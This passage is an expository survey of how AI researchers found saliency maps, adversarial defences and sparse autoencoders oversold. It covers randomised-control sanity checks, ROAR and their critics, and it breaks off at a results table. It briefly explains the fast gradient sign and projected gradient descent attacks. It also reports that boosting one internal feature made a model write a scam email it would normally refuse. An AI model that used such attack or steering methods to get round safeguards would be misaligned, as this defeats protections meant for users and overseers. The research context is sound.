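# How research communities notice that a dominant AI safety method is oversold

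## The three methods, what they promised and how they became dominant

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Much of their work goes into methods for making a model harder to fool or for finding out why it produced a particular output. A method becomes dominant when leading laboratories build teams and software around it and many of the new papers on a problem are variations on it. Several times since 2013, a method has become dominant before anyone had shown that it did its job better than something simpler. Researchers then found, over months or years, that it was less effective than its reputation implied.

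Three cases are well documented. Saliency maps are images meant to show which parts of an input mattered most to a model's output. Adversarial defences are changes to a model or its training that are meant to stop an attacker from fooling it with small alterations to the input. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break a language model's internal activity into pieces that people hope to interpret. Researchers later reported negative results for all three methods, and some of the researchers who had backed them retreated, meaning that they visibly cut their claims, effort or funding.

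All three methods concern neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights adjusted during training, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An image classifier takes in pixel values, scores each class ("dog", "fire engine") and answers with the highest-scoring one. A language model takes in text and computes probabilities for what comes next. Between input and output, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Looking at these numbers directly explains very little, which is why people call such models black boxes.

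### What "oversold" means

To be useful, a method must help with some job. A downstream task is a job that researchers can describe without mentioning the method, such as detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. A baseline is a simpler or older method that researchers run on the same task for comparison.

The usual simple baseline for research on the inside of models is a linear probe, a classifier that reads a model's activations. A researcher collects inputs that have some property and inputs that lack it, records the activation x for each, and fits weights w and a constant c so that w·x + c is positive when the property is present. In the crudest version, the researcher skips the fitting, subtracts the average activation for inputs without the property from the average for inputs with it, and uses the difference as w.

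A method is oversold when its claimed usefulness exceeds its measured advantage over the best simple alternative for the same task. Suppose a new detector catches 90% of harmful requests and a linear probe catches 88% with the same number of false alarms. The detector's measured advantage is two percentage points. If its developers claimed that it made detection possible, they oversold it, even though the 90% figure is accurate. If the probe had caught only 40%, the same claim would have been fair.

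Overselling differs from both fraud and ordinary failure. Fraud requires someone to invent data or knowingly misreport it, and nothing in the early papers on these three methods suggests that; most came with published code so that others could check the results. In an ordinary failure, researchers try an idea, it doesn't work, and they say so, and nobody has claimed more for it than it delivered. Overselling can happen even when the numbers are honest and the authors are careful, and the people doing it may not be the authors.

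Under this definition, nobody knows how large the gap is until somebody runs the baseline on the downstream task. In the meantime, researchers rely on a proxy metric, an easily measured score that stands in for the usefulness people care about.

### Saliency maps, 2013 to 2017

The basic saliency map comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). The paper starts with a simple case in which a class score is a weighted sum of pixels. If S = 4p₁ + 0.1p₂, the weights show that the first pixel matters forty times as much as the second. A deep network is not a weighted sum overall, but a weighted sum approximates it close to any particular image. The weights of that approximation are the gradient, which gives the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel changes a little. The map shows the size of the gradient at every pixel, using the largest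 value across the three colour channels for colour images. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network.

The gradient measures sensitivity to tiny changes. Simonyan and colleagues expected the sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and they tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in a public competition. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. This was respectable for a network trained only on image labels, and it beat the group's own entry from the year before, which had trained on object locations and had an error of 50.0%. The paper's claims were also modest, presenting the maps as a way to find and outline objects and making no promise about trust or safety.

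Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, were already using a related visualisation technique to look for faults in a leading image classifier, though. They reported that it led them to designs that outperformed the original on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. This is about the closest thing to a downstream result in the early literature.

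By 2016 the promises had grown. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) moved the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative values to zero. This produces a blurry heat map, 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes, that highlights the cat when one asks about "cat" and the dog when one asks about "dog". The paper presented Grad-CAM as a way to expose bias in training data and to help users place "appropriate trust" in a model, and reported that untrained people could use it to tell a stronger network from a weaker one. When the method was used to draw boxes around objects, its error for the top prediction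 was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for the 2013 gradient method on the same network and 57.2% for CAM, an older technique that required changing and retraining the network. CAM did slightly better when scored on the top five predictions.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) identified a defect in plain gradients. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives x no credit, although x is the only input. The paper proposed integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from a neutral starting point (such as a black image) to the actual input, then multiplies by the difference between the two. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so x receives 2 × ½ = 1, which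 is exactly how much the function rose.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed that attribution could show a doctor which part of a medical image led to a network's recommendation. They also wrote that attribution methods are "hard to evaluate empirically". When an attribution map looks wrong, the map may be faulty or the network may really be using the wrong pixels, and they could not think of a test to tell these apart. They instead chose axioms, properties that any sensible method ought to have, and proved that their method satisfied them. Such proofs rule out some bad methods but provide little evidence about whether a doctor using the map makes better decisions.

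A few months later, in *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tried to reduce the speckle in gradient maps. Their procedure adds random noise to the image, computes a map, repeats this up to about 50 times and averages the results. The averaged maps look much cleaner, but there was "no ground truth" to score them against, so the team judged by eye whether the highlights stayed on the object. They acknowledged that one cannot know in advance whether the speckle is an artefact or a faithful picture of how the network classifies. If it were faithful, smoothing would make the map look better but represent the network less accurately.

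### Adversarial defences, 2014 to 2018

Around the time of the first saliency maps, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described how someone can make a network err by changing an input so slightly that it is indistinguishable from an ordinary one. Inputs deliberately changed in this way became known as adversarial examples. The paper suggested that they are extremely rare yet close to practically every normal input, much as the rational numbers are scattered through the number line.

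In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simpler explanation, that networks behave too much like weighted sums. If a score adds up 10,000 pixels with weights of size 0.01, shifting every pixel by 0.03, each in the harmful direction, changes the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3. The shifts would be hard to see on a scale from 0 to 1, but their total may be enough to change the answer. This explanation led to a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to each pixel and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the error. It also suggested a defence, adversarial training, which generates such examples during training and teaches the model the right answers to them.

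A defence aims to keep the classifier's answer the same when a correctly classified image x becomes x + δ, for every change δ that moves no pixel by more than ε. Researchers also use other measures of size, such as the number of pixels altered. Even if each pixel could only move up by ε or down by ε, a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit would have 2⁷⁸⁴ altered versions, a number with 237 digits. Nobody can try them all, so researchers run an attack, which searches for a δ that changes the answer, and report how often it succeeds.

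One early success by that measure was defensive distillation. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network normally, except that they divided its scores by a large "temperature" before turning them into probabilities, which spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. They then trained a second network on these probabilities instead of the original labels. The success rate of their attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed. The Army Research Laboratory had sponsored the work, which they described in their conclusion as "a new foundation for securing systems based on deep learning".

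Papernot and colleagues had tested the defence against their own attack, and they wrote that it "could still be vulnerable to other attacks". But they also argued that defensive distillation would not start an arms race, because even an attacker who knew about it had no clear way to exploit that knowledge. They attributed its success to distillation shrinking the gradients that attackers follow, by a factor as large as 10³⁰. In hindsight, this explanation should have made readers cautious, because a vanishing gradient proves little. In the flat function from the previous section, the slope at x = 2 is zero, yet a big enough step still takes the output from 1 to 0. A gradient-based attack can fail because no adversarial example exists or because the gradient doesn't show where one is. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a survey from January 2018, still gave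 defensive distillation its own heading because it was popular, though it also noted a reported attack that broke it.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted to get away from defences that answer one known attack. They wrote the whole problem as a single expression:

min over θ of the average, over images x with label y, of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

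θ stands for the network's weights and L for its error. The inner part represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted change that causes the largest error, and the outer part represents the trainer, who chooses weights that keep that error small. For the attacker they used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps like Goodfellow's and moves the image back inside the limit whenever a step exceeds it. When they started this search from 100,000 random points around an image, the final error was nearly the same each time, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their best networks kept 89% accuracy under attack on digits and 46% on CIFAR10.

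"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach", a large claim to rest on 46% accuracy under attack. But the paper also acknowledged that its search could miss isolated points with much higher error, released the code, and invited anyone to attack the networks in a public challenge.

Competitions did a lot to spread the subject. Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, ran a contest for attacks and defences at NIPS 2017, the leading machine-learning conference (since renamed NeurIPS). Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues described the contest in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). The organisers scored each defence by its accuracy against other teams' attacks, 91 designed to cause any wrong answer and 65 designed to cause a particular one. The rules limited the attacks to fixed programs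 that could not interact with the defence they faced. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) reported that its defence, which removes adversarial noise from the image before classification, came first among 107 teams. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reported that its own model, which the organisers had released as a free baseline, led an early round of 70 entries with 95.3%, and that most of the final entries then built on it.

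### Sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2024

When interest in interpretability moved from image classifiers to language models, researchers began asking what the internal activations represent rather than which inputs mattered. Single neurons turned out to be poor units of analysis because many respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network can store far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

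An SAE is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. It takes an activation x from the language model and computes

z = σ(Wx + b), then x̂ = W′z + b′

The first step, the encoder, multiplies x by a table of learned weights W, adds constants b, and applies σ, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result is a list z, usually much longer than x. Each entry is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per latent (a column of W′), each multiplied by how active its latent is. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the entries of z, which keeps most latents at zero.

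For example, let x = (3, 4), and give the dictionary three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Use them as the rows of W and the columns of W′, with b = (−4, −4, 0) and b′ = 0. Then Wx = (3, 4, 5), adding b gives (−1, 0, 5), and applying σ gives z = (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect copy from one active latent. The values z = (3, 4, 0) would also rebuild x perfectly, but with λ = 0.1 their sparsity penalty is 0.7 instead of 0.5, so training favours the single latent. Training would also lower that latent's value from 5 to 4.95, because this makes the copy slightly less accurate but reduces the total loss to 0.4975. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage, and people who build SAEs have worked hard to remove it.

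The surge of interest in SAEs began in autumn 2023, when Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and separately Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reported that SAEs could extract readable latents from small language models. Anthropic's model had only one layer, so it was unclear whether the results would carry over to models people use. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues addressed this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* by training SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in commercial use. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents.

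One latent was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others were active on insecure code, scam emails, deception and biological weapons. The team could also increase a latent's activation by hand, and when they did this with the scam-email latent, the model wrote a scam email that it would normally have refused to write. The hope for safety was that latents would provide a "test set", a way to tell whether a model that seems safe in training will stay safe once people use it.

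The statistics were less tidy than the examples. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given piece of text, and together they left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. About 65% of the 34 million latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they never became active over ten million pieces of text, which left roughly 12 million that did.

Templeton and colleagues gave more warnings about their own work than most papers in this history do. They told readers not to infer much from the existence of a deception latent, since a model can represent lying without lying. Under the heading "Inability to Evaluate", they wrote that "it's unclear that they're really getting at the fundamental thing we care about", referring to their training objective and the trends they had fitted to it. In a few case studies, they also tried a simple alternative, building probe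 directions by subtraction from the same handful of examples that had led them to each latent. The probe directions were harder to interpret and mostly worse at steering the model, but they added that it remained to be seen whether this gave the latents a compelling advantage in practice. The comparison used very few examples and about the weakest probe one can make.

Google DeepMind committed to SAEs at about the same time. In a 2024 progress update, its interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Later that year the company released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs trained on its open Gemma 2 language models, so outside researchers didn't have to train their own, which is the most expensive step. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by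 29 researchers from companies, non-profits and universities, described the family of techniques that includes SAEs as the most popular of its kind in the field and listed a page or more of that family's limitations.

### What the rises had in common

Researchers could not check results against the truth in any of the three cases. Nobody knows for certain which pixels a classifier used or which concepts a language model holds. Defences have an exact goal, but researchers cannot try every δ, so a failed attack shows only that one search failed. Mądry and colleagues observed of earlier work that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst case.

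Meanwhile, the results looked very persuasive. A heat map highlights the dog, a latent activates for one famous bridge and apparently nothing else of consequence, and an attack success rate falls from 95.89% to 0.45%. These observations are real, but readers will naturally go further and infer that the map shows the network's reasons or that the model is now secure.

Each field also had standard measures of progress. For saliency maps, the measure was often the error in drawing boxes around objects, which Sundararajan and colleagues had criticised because a network may legitimately use an object's surroundings. For defences, it was accuracy against a fixed set of attacks. SAE researchers mostly used L0, the average number of latents active at once, and loss recovered, which tracks how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's copies replace its real activations. *Improving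 Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, presented a Google DeepMind design that needed about half as many active latents for a comparable copy, a clear improvement on the standard measures. The team then had people rate latents from the old and new designs, in most cases without telling them which was which. On a scale from 0 (not interpretable) to 2 (interpretable), the new design scored 0.13 higher, a difference that was not statistically significant in the team's test. The team wrote that an SAE can do well on the usual metrics and still be of no use, and that the field had no agreed way to measure usefulness for downstream tasks.

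The methods were easy to adopt. Grad-CAM came with code and an online demo, and SmoothGrad with code and a gallery of more than 200 images. Foolbox and CleverHans were libraries of ready-made adversarial attacks, and *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) records that their developers also helped to organise the competitions. The methods' backers already had a following in the field. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad both came from Google, and the SAE work came from two of the best-known AI laboratories. Because free code and a famous sponsor can make a method popular, its popularity is weak evidence that it works, though plenty of good methods have spread the same way.

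### The memo that declared the problem solved

People who cite a paper's result may leave out its caveats. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which was arguing against restrictions on open-source AI, submitted written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. The firm wrote that advocates of safety rules often point to the black-box nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The same passage appeared that November in a letter to President Biden, whose signatories included the firm's founders as well as the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the programmer John Carmack.

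The statement was false, and no interpretability team had claimed anything like it. People began arguing over who was responsible in May 2024, when *Scaling Monosemanticity* was published. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT who had published predictions about the paper, argued that how Anthropic promoted its research had consequences outside the field, and that the memo seemed to be one of them. Others found this unfair. They replied that Anthropic's researchers had repeatedly said how much remained unsolved, and one commenter thought the firm behind the memo had lied to governments rather than fallen for anyone's hype. Casper accepted much of this, but maintained that if officials come to believe interpretability is solved, one has to ask where they got the idea, and that headline claims about readable latents in large models probably contribute. Both sides could cite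 a remark that Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, made to The New York Times that month. He said that there were "lots of other challenges ahead" but that the scariest one "no longer seems like a roadblock".

In June 2024 Carmack said he had not proofread the letter to Biden, and both he and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, conceded the claim was wrong.

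## Running the method on a network that has learned nothing

Nobody knows which pixels a trained network really used, but researchers can easily build a network that they know has learned nothing. In this test, called a randomised control, they fill the same architecture with random weights and run the method again. If the explanations of the two networks look much alike, the trained network's explanation was never evidence about what that network had learned.

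An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a map that neatly outlines the dog appears for 90% of images when the network has learned to recognise dogs, and for 90% when its weights are random. The ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the map is no evidence that the network has learned to recognise dogs. If the map appeared for only 10% of images when the weights were random, the ratio would be 9, which is fairly strong evidence. Testing a method on a random network can only rule the method out, though, because a method whose output changes with the weights may still describe them badly.

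### Warnings in 2017 and 2018

Some early tests instead changed something that should not matter and checked whether the saliency map stayed the same. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) subtracted 1 from every pixel in images of handwritten digits, then altered the constants in the network's first layer to cancel the shift. The original and altered networks had the same weights, gradients and answers.

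A one-pixel version shows what can go wrong. Suppose the first network computes 2x and its pixel is 0.5, so the output is 1. The second network computes 2x + 2 and its pixel is −0.5, so the output is also 1. The gradient is 2 in both, but many saliency methods multiply the gradient by the input, which gives 1 for the first network and −1 for the second.

Whether integrated gradients passed depended on its starting point. Kindermans and colleagues first shifted the images by a single number. The maps for the original and shifted images differed when the starting point was an image of zeros, but agreed when it was an image of the darkest pixel value. When they shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead, the maps no longer agreed even with the darkest-pixel starting point, and the checkerboard appeared in the map. They also used a hand-drawn cat to build a shift that would produce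 an attribution they had chosen.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou reported in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017) that small changes to an image can radically change its saliency map. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) studied Guided Backprop, a popular variant of the gradient map that sets negative values to zero at each step back through the network. Its pictures look much cleaner than plain gradients. The researchers' mathematical analysis suggested that this is because, under certain conditions, the method partly reconstructs the input image, even when the weights are random.

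### The sanity checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this suspicion into a test that anyone could run. Most of the team worked at Google, and one member, Been Kim, had co-written SmoothGrad the year before.

Their first test randomises the model's weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they computed a map for the trained network, replaced the weights of the top layer (the one nearest the output) with random numbers, and computed the map again. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until every layer was random. In the other version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact, to see which layers a map depends on. They used Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs, and small networks trained on digits and on pictures of clothes.

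To compare two maps, the team used several measures of similarity:

- Spearman rank correlation puts the pixels in order of importance and compares the two orders. The team computed it once with the signs of the map and once on absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel counted for or against the class.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, using the average, the spread and the covariance of the values.
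- A third measure correlates the directions of the local edges in the two maps.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM's heat maps changed substantially when the team randomised the network's weights. Guided Backprop's maps showed no change, however much of the network they randomised. They reported the same for Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map to get finer detail. Randomising single layers gave matching results.

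Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. In one example, the outline of a small bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the similarity of absolute values stayed high. But the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so someone who only looked for the bird would have missed damage that showed in the signs of the values.

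In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If a method explains how images relate to their labels, its maps for this network should differ from its maps for one trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues gave the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. An explanation that stays the same when the diagnoses are randomised does not explain the link between scan and diagnosis. The maps from gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM clearly changed. Guided Backprop still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer, and the digit also stayed visible in the maps from integrated gradients.

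The team then compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no model or training data, but its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially Guided Backprop's. The team traced part of the resemblance to the architecture, using a network with a single layer that slides one 3-by-3 filter over the image. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby filter positions are active. This pattern of activity is the same throughout a uniform area, so the map is flat there, but it changes at an edge, so the edge shows up whatever the filter's weights are.

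Two of these verdicts, Grad-CAM's pass and Guided Grad-CAM's failure, are less secure than the rest. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores were close to those of Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, at the top of the range, so its pass depends on the measure. Guided Grad-CAM is the product of the Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop maps, so it should change when the Grad-CAM map does. But in the reviews NIPS published of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), one referee pointed out that the submission's Guided Grad-CAM pictures looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backprop ones. The case against Guided Backprop does not depend on those pictures, and Nie's analysis also supports it.

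### Why multiplying by the input hides the damage

A tiny linear model is enough to show how a map can keep the look of an image when the weights are random. Take an image of six pixels, with a bright stroke in the middle and a black background:

x = (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0)

Let the trained weights be w = (1, −3, 2, −2, 3, −1) and the random ones v = (−3, 2, 3, 1, −2, 1). In a linear model the gradient is the list of weights. Without their signs, the two gradient maps are (1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 1) and (3, 2, 3, 1, 2, 1). Their correlation is 0, so anyone comparing them can tell that something has changed.

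Multiplying each by the image gives the maps (0, 0, 2, −2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0). Both are blank on the background and bright on the stroke, and their correlation is 0.85 when signs are ignored. Nearly all of that agreement comes from the image, which forces four of the six entries to zero in both maps. The signs agree on one bright pixel and disagree on the other, as they might by chance, which is why the signed comparison revealed a difference that viewers missed. For a linear model with a black starting image, integrated gradients gives the same maps as gradient times input.

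*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of the final multiplication on a real network by computing integrated gradients with and without it. Without it, the maps for Inception looked random from the third randomised layer on, and their SSIM was about half as high. On text, even the standard version was sensitive to random weights. Software for text usually adds up the scores over the hundreds of numbers that represent each word, and the input's pattern cancels out in the sum. So integrated gradients fails the sanity check on pictures when people view the maps without signs, but passes it on movie reviews. The paper recommended that users look at their maps both ways.

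### Removing pixels at random

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, left the network's weights alone and used a random map as the control. ROAR (remove and retrain), their procedure, replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest in every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and records its accuracy. If the map had found the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall sharply. For comparison, they also removed pixels chosen at random and pixels chosen by an edge detector.

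The retraining takes a lot of compute, but it is important. When the team removed a random 90% of the pixels and did not retrain, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. After retraining, it was 63.53%. Most of the first drop came from showing the network grey-speckled images unlike any it had seen, rather than from the loss of information. Earlier tests had skipped retraining, so almost any map could have looked good in them. On artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, the team showed that even the worst possible ranking, with every useless feature first, appears to succeed without retraining.

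"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested 18 variants of saliency methods on three image collections, which required 540 altered datasets and five networks for each setting. Gradients, Guided Backprop and integrated gradients did no better than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad, as described in its paper, did worse than a single unsmoothed map and took 15 times the computation. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their average, and SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each map before averaging, both did far better than random. No paper had described SmoothGrad-Squared, but it was the default setting in SmoothGrad's published code, so people who ran the code with that setting had been using a better method than the one they cited.

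Plain gradients therefore passed one control and failed another. They depend on the weights, which is all that the sanity checks require, but the pixels they pick out carry no more information for a retrained network than pixels chosen at random. Hooker's team acknowledged that the map describes the original network, not the retrained one. The retrained network may learn to use pixels that the original ignored, especially since neighbouring pixels are often nearly the same.

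This probably favours smooth maps, because removing a solid block also removes the neighbours that could fill in for it. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a smaller run on CIFAR10. When integrated gradients or Guided Backprop was used to choose which pixels to remove, the network kept its accuracy until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM did much better. The team suspected that its smoothness helped, because smoothing the maps from their own method raised that method's score to the same level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. ROAR's finding that popular methods do worse than chance is striking, but its ranking of the better methods is doubtful.

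### What the critics of the sanity checks found

One of the referees had already doubted the label test in 2018, because the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorise the image, and then a good method would rightly give similar maps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) made a similar argument about random weights. The digit is the only thing in a digit image, and even a random network responds to it. The correct map for that network may well highlight the digit, as the correct map for a trained network does. In that case the maps match because of the task, and the match can't be used to judge the method.

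They built tasks without this flaw. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. In another, they put an unrelated shape next to the digit and trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the shape. In a third, they joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop now produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and it did as well as plain gradients at highlighting the object that determined the answer. The evidence is mostly example pictures judged by eye, but a few counterexamples are enough to refute the general claim that Guided Backprop ignores the model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also concludes that a failed check is a result about a particular combination of method, network and task.

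Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, attacked the scoring. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent random speckle, σ_AB is about zero and the factor nearly vanishes, which the sanity check counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise every time would get top marks. Plain gradients are notoriously noisy, so some of their apparent success may come from the noise.

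Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same. Cascading randomisation starts at the top, so the lower layers still respond to a face or a fish and ignore the lake behind it. Some modern networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised single layers of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have been inaccurate.

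Finally, they ran an occlusion test, blurring the regions that each map ranked highest and recording how far the network's confidence fell. Guided Backprop beat gradients and integrated gradients by a wide margin, as did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that Binder and four of the co-authors had helped invent. This result is weaker than it looks, because in a photograph with one centred object, any map that highlights the object will do well, and an edge detector may highlight it without using the network.

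According to Binder's team, Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients passes the cascading test if one keeps the signs of the attributions. This agrees with the signed correlations that Adebayo and colleagues had published themselves.

None of the critics disputed the central idea. Yona and Greenfeld wrote that nobody should use a method for debugging if its output is independent of the model, and Binder's team accepted the check as a yes-or-no test of whether randomisation has any effect. Even after their criticism, the test still shows that on the standard image collections, a Guided Backprop map that looks right is almost no evidence of what the network learned, and that looking right is a poor reason to trust any saliency map. But it doesn't show that a method with a lower similarity score is better, or that a method that fails on ImageNet ignores the model everywhere.

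### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

SAE researchers had used this control from the start. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried it on their one-layer model and found that latents from the trained model scored clearly higher for interpretability than latents from a random one. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more structure from a model trained on chess games than from one with random weights. Both results were reassuring, but neither came from a large language model.

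Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the experiment on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on several randomised versions. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. In another, they randomised everything except the learned embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token, which is a word or part of a word). They also used the models' own weights from before training. As a control, they fed a trained model new random noise in place of the embedding each time a token appeared.

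Tens of thousands of latents are too many for people to check by hand, so the team scored them automatically. A language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a short explanation, such as "words about the sea". The model then gets passages with certain words marked and judges, from the explanation alone, whether the marks show where the latent was active. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

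For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the noise control scored close to guessing. The SAE often copied the activations about equally well for both versions, too. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, which fits what Bricken's team had seen. The comparison with random versions therefore became less reassuring as the models got larger and more like the ones people care about.

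The likely reason resembles Yona and Greenfeld's argument about digits. A random network still produces different activations for "whale" and "tax" because the inputs differ. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "whale", and the explanation "the word whale" is accurate. The score is valid as a description of when the latent is active, but people are wrong to take it as a sign that the model has learned a concept. Using toy models, the team showed that random layers can preserve the sparse structure of their input and may even sharpen it, but they left open which effect matters more in language models.

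They also found that trained and random models do differ in the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens. A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract ideas, but stayed low in random models. The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction.

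Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. The paper's earlier title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Its current title, which is about metrics, better describes what they tested.

### Randomising the autoencoder instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true directions were known. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding together about 20 of them, using some directions far more often than others. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each the correct number of total and active latents. A good SAE should recover the 3,200 directions.

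All four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, which usually counts as a decent result. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 43%. In an easier version where all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK, one of the other three, recovered only 3 of 3,200. These results are a reason to prefer TopK rather than to reject SAEs in general. They also show that the copying score is an unreliable guide to whether an SAE has found the true directions, because in the harder setting it was the same for the SAE that found 43% as for those that found 7–9%.

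For real activations, from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3, the team kept the language model as it was and randomised parts of the SAE. In one baseline they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each latent is active. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The headline comparison is between fully trained SAEs and these partly random ones:

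| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents (automatic score) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
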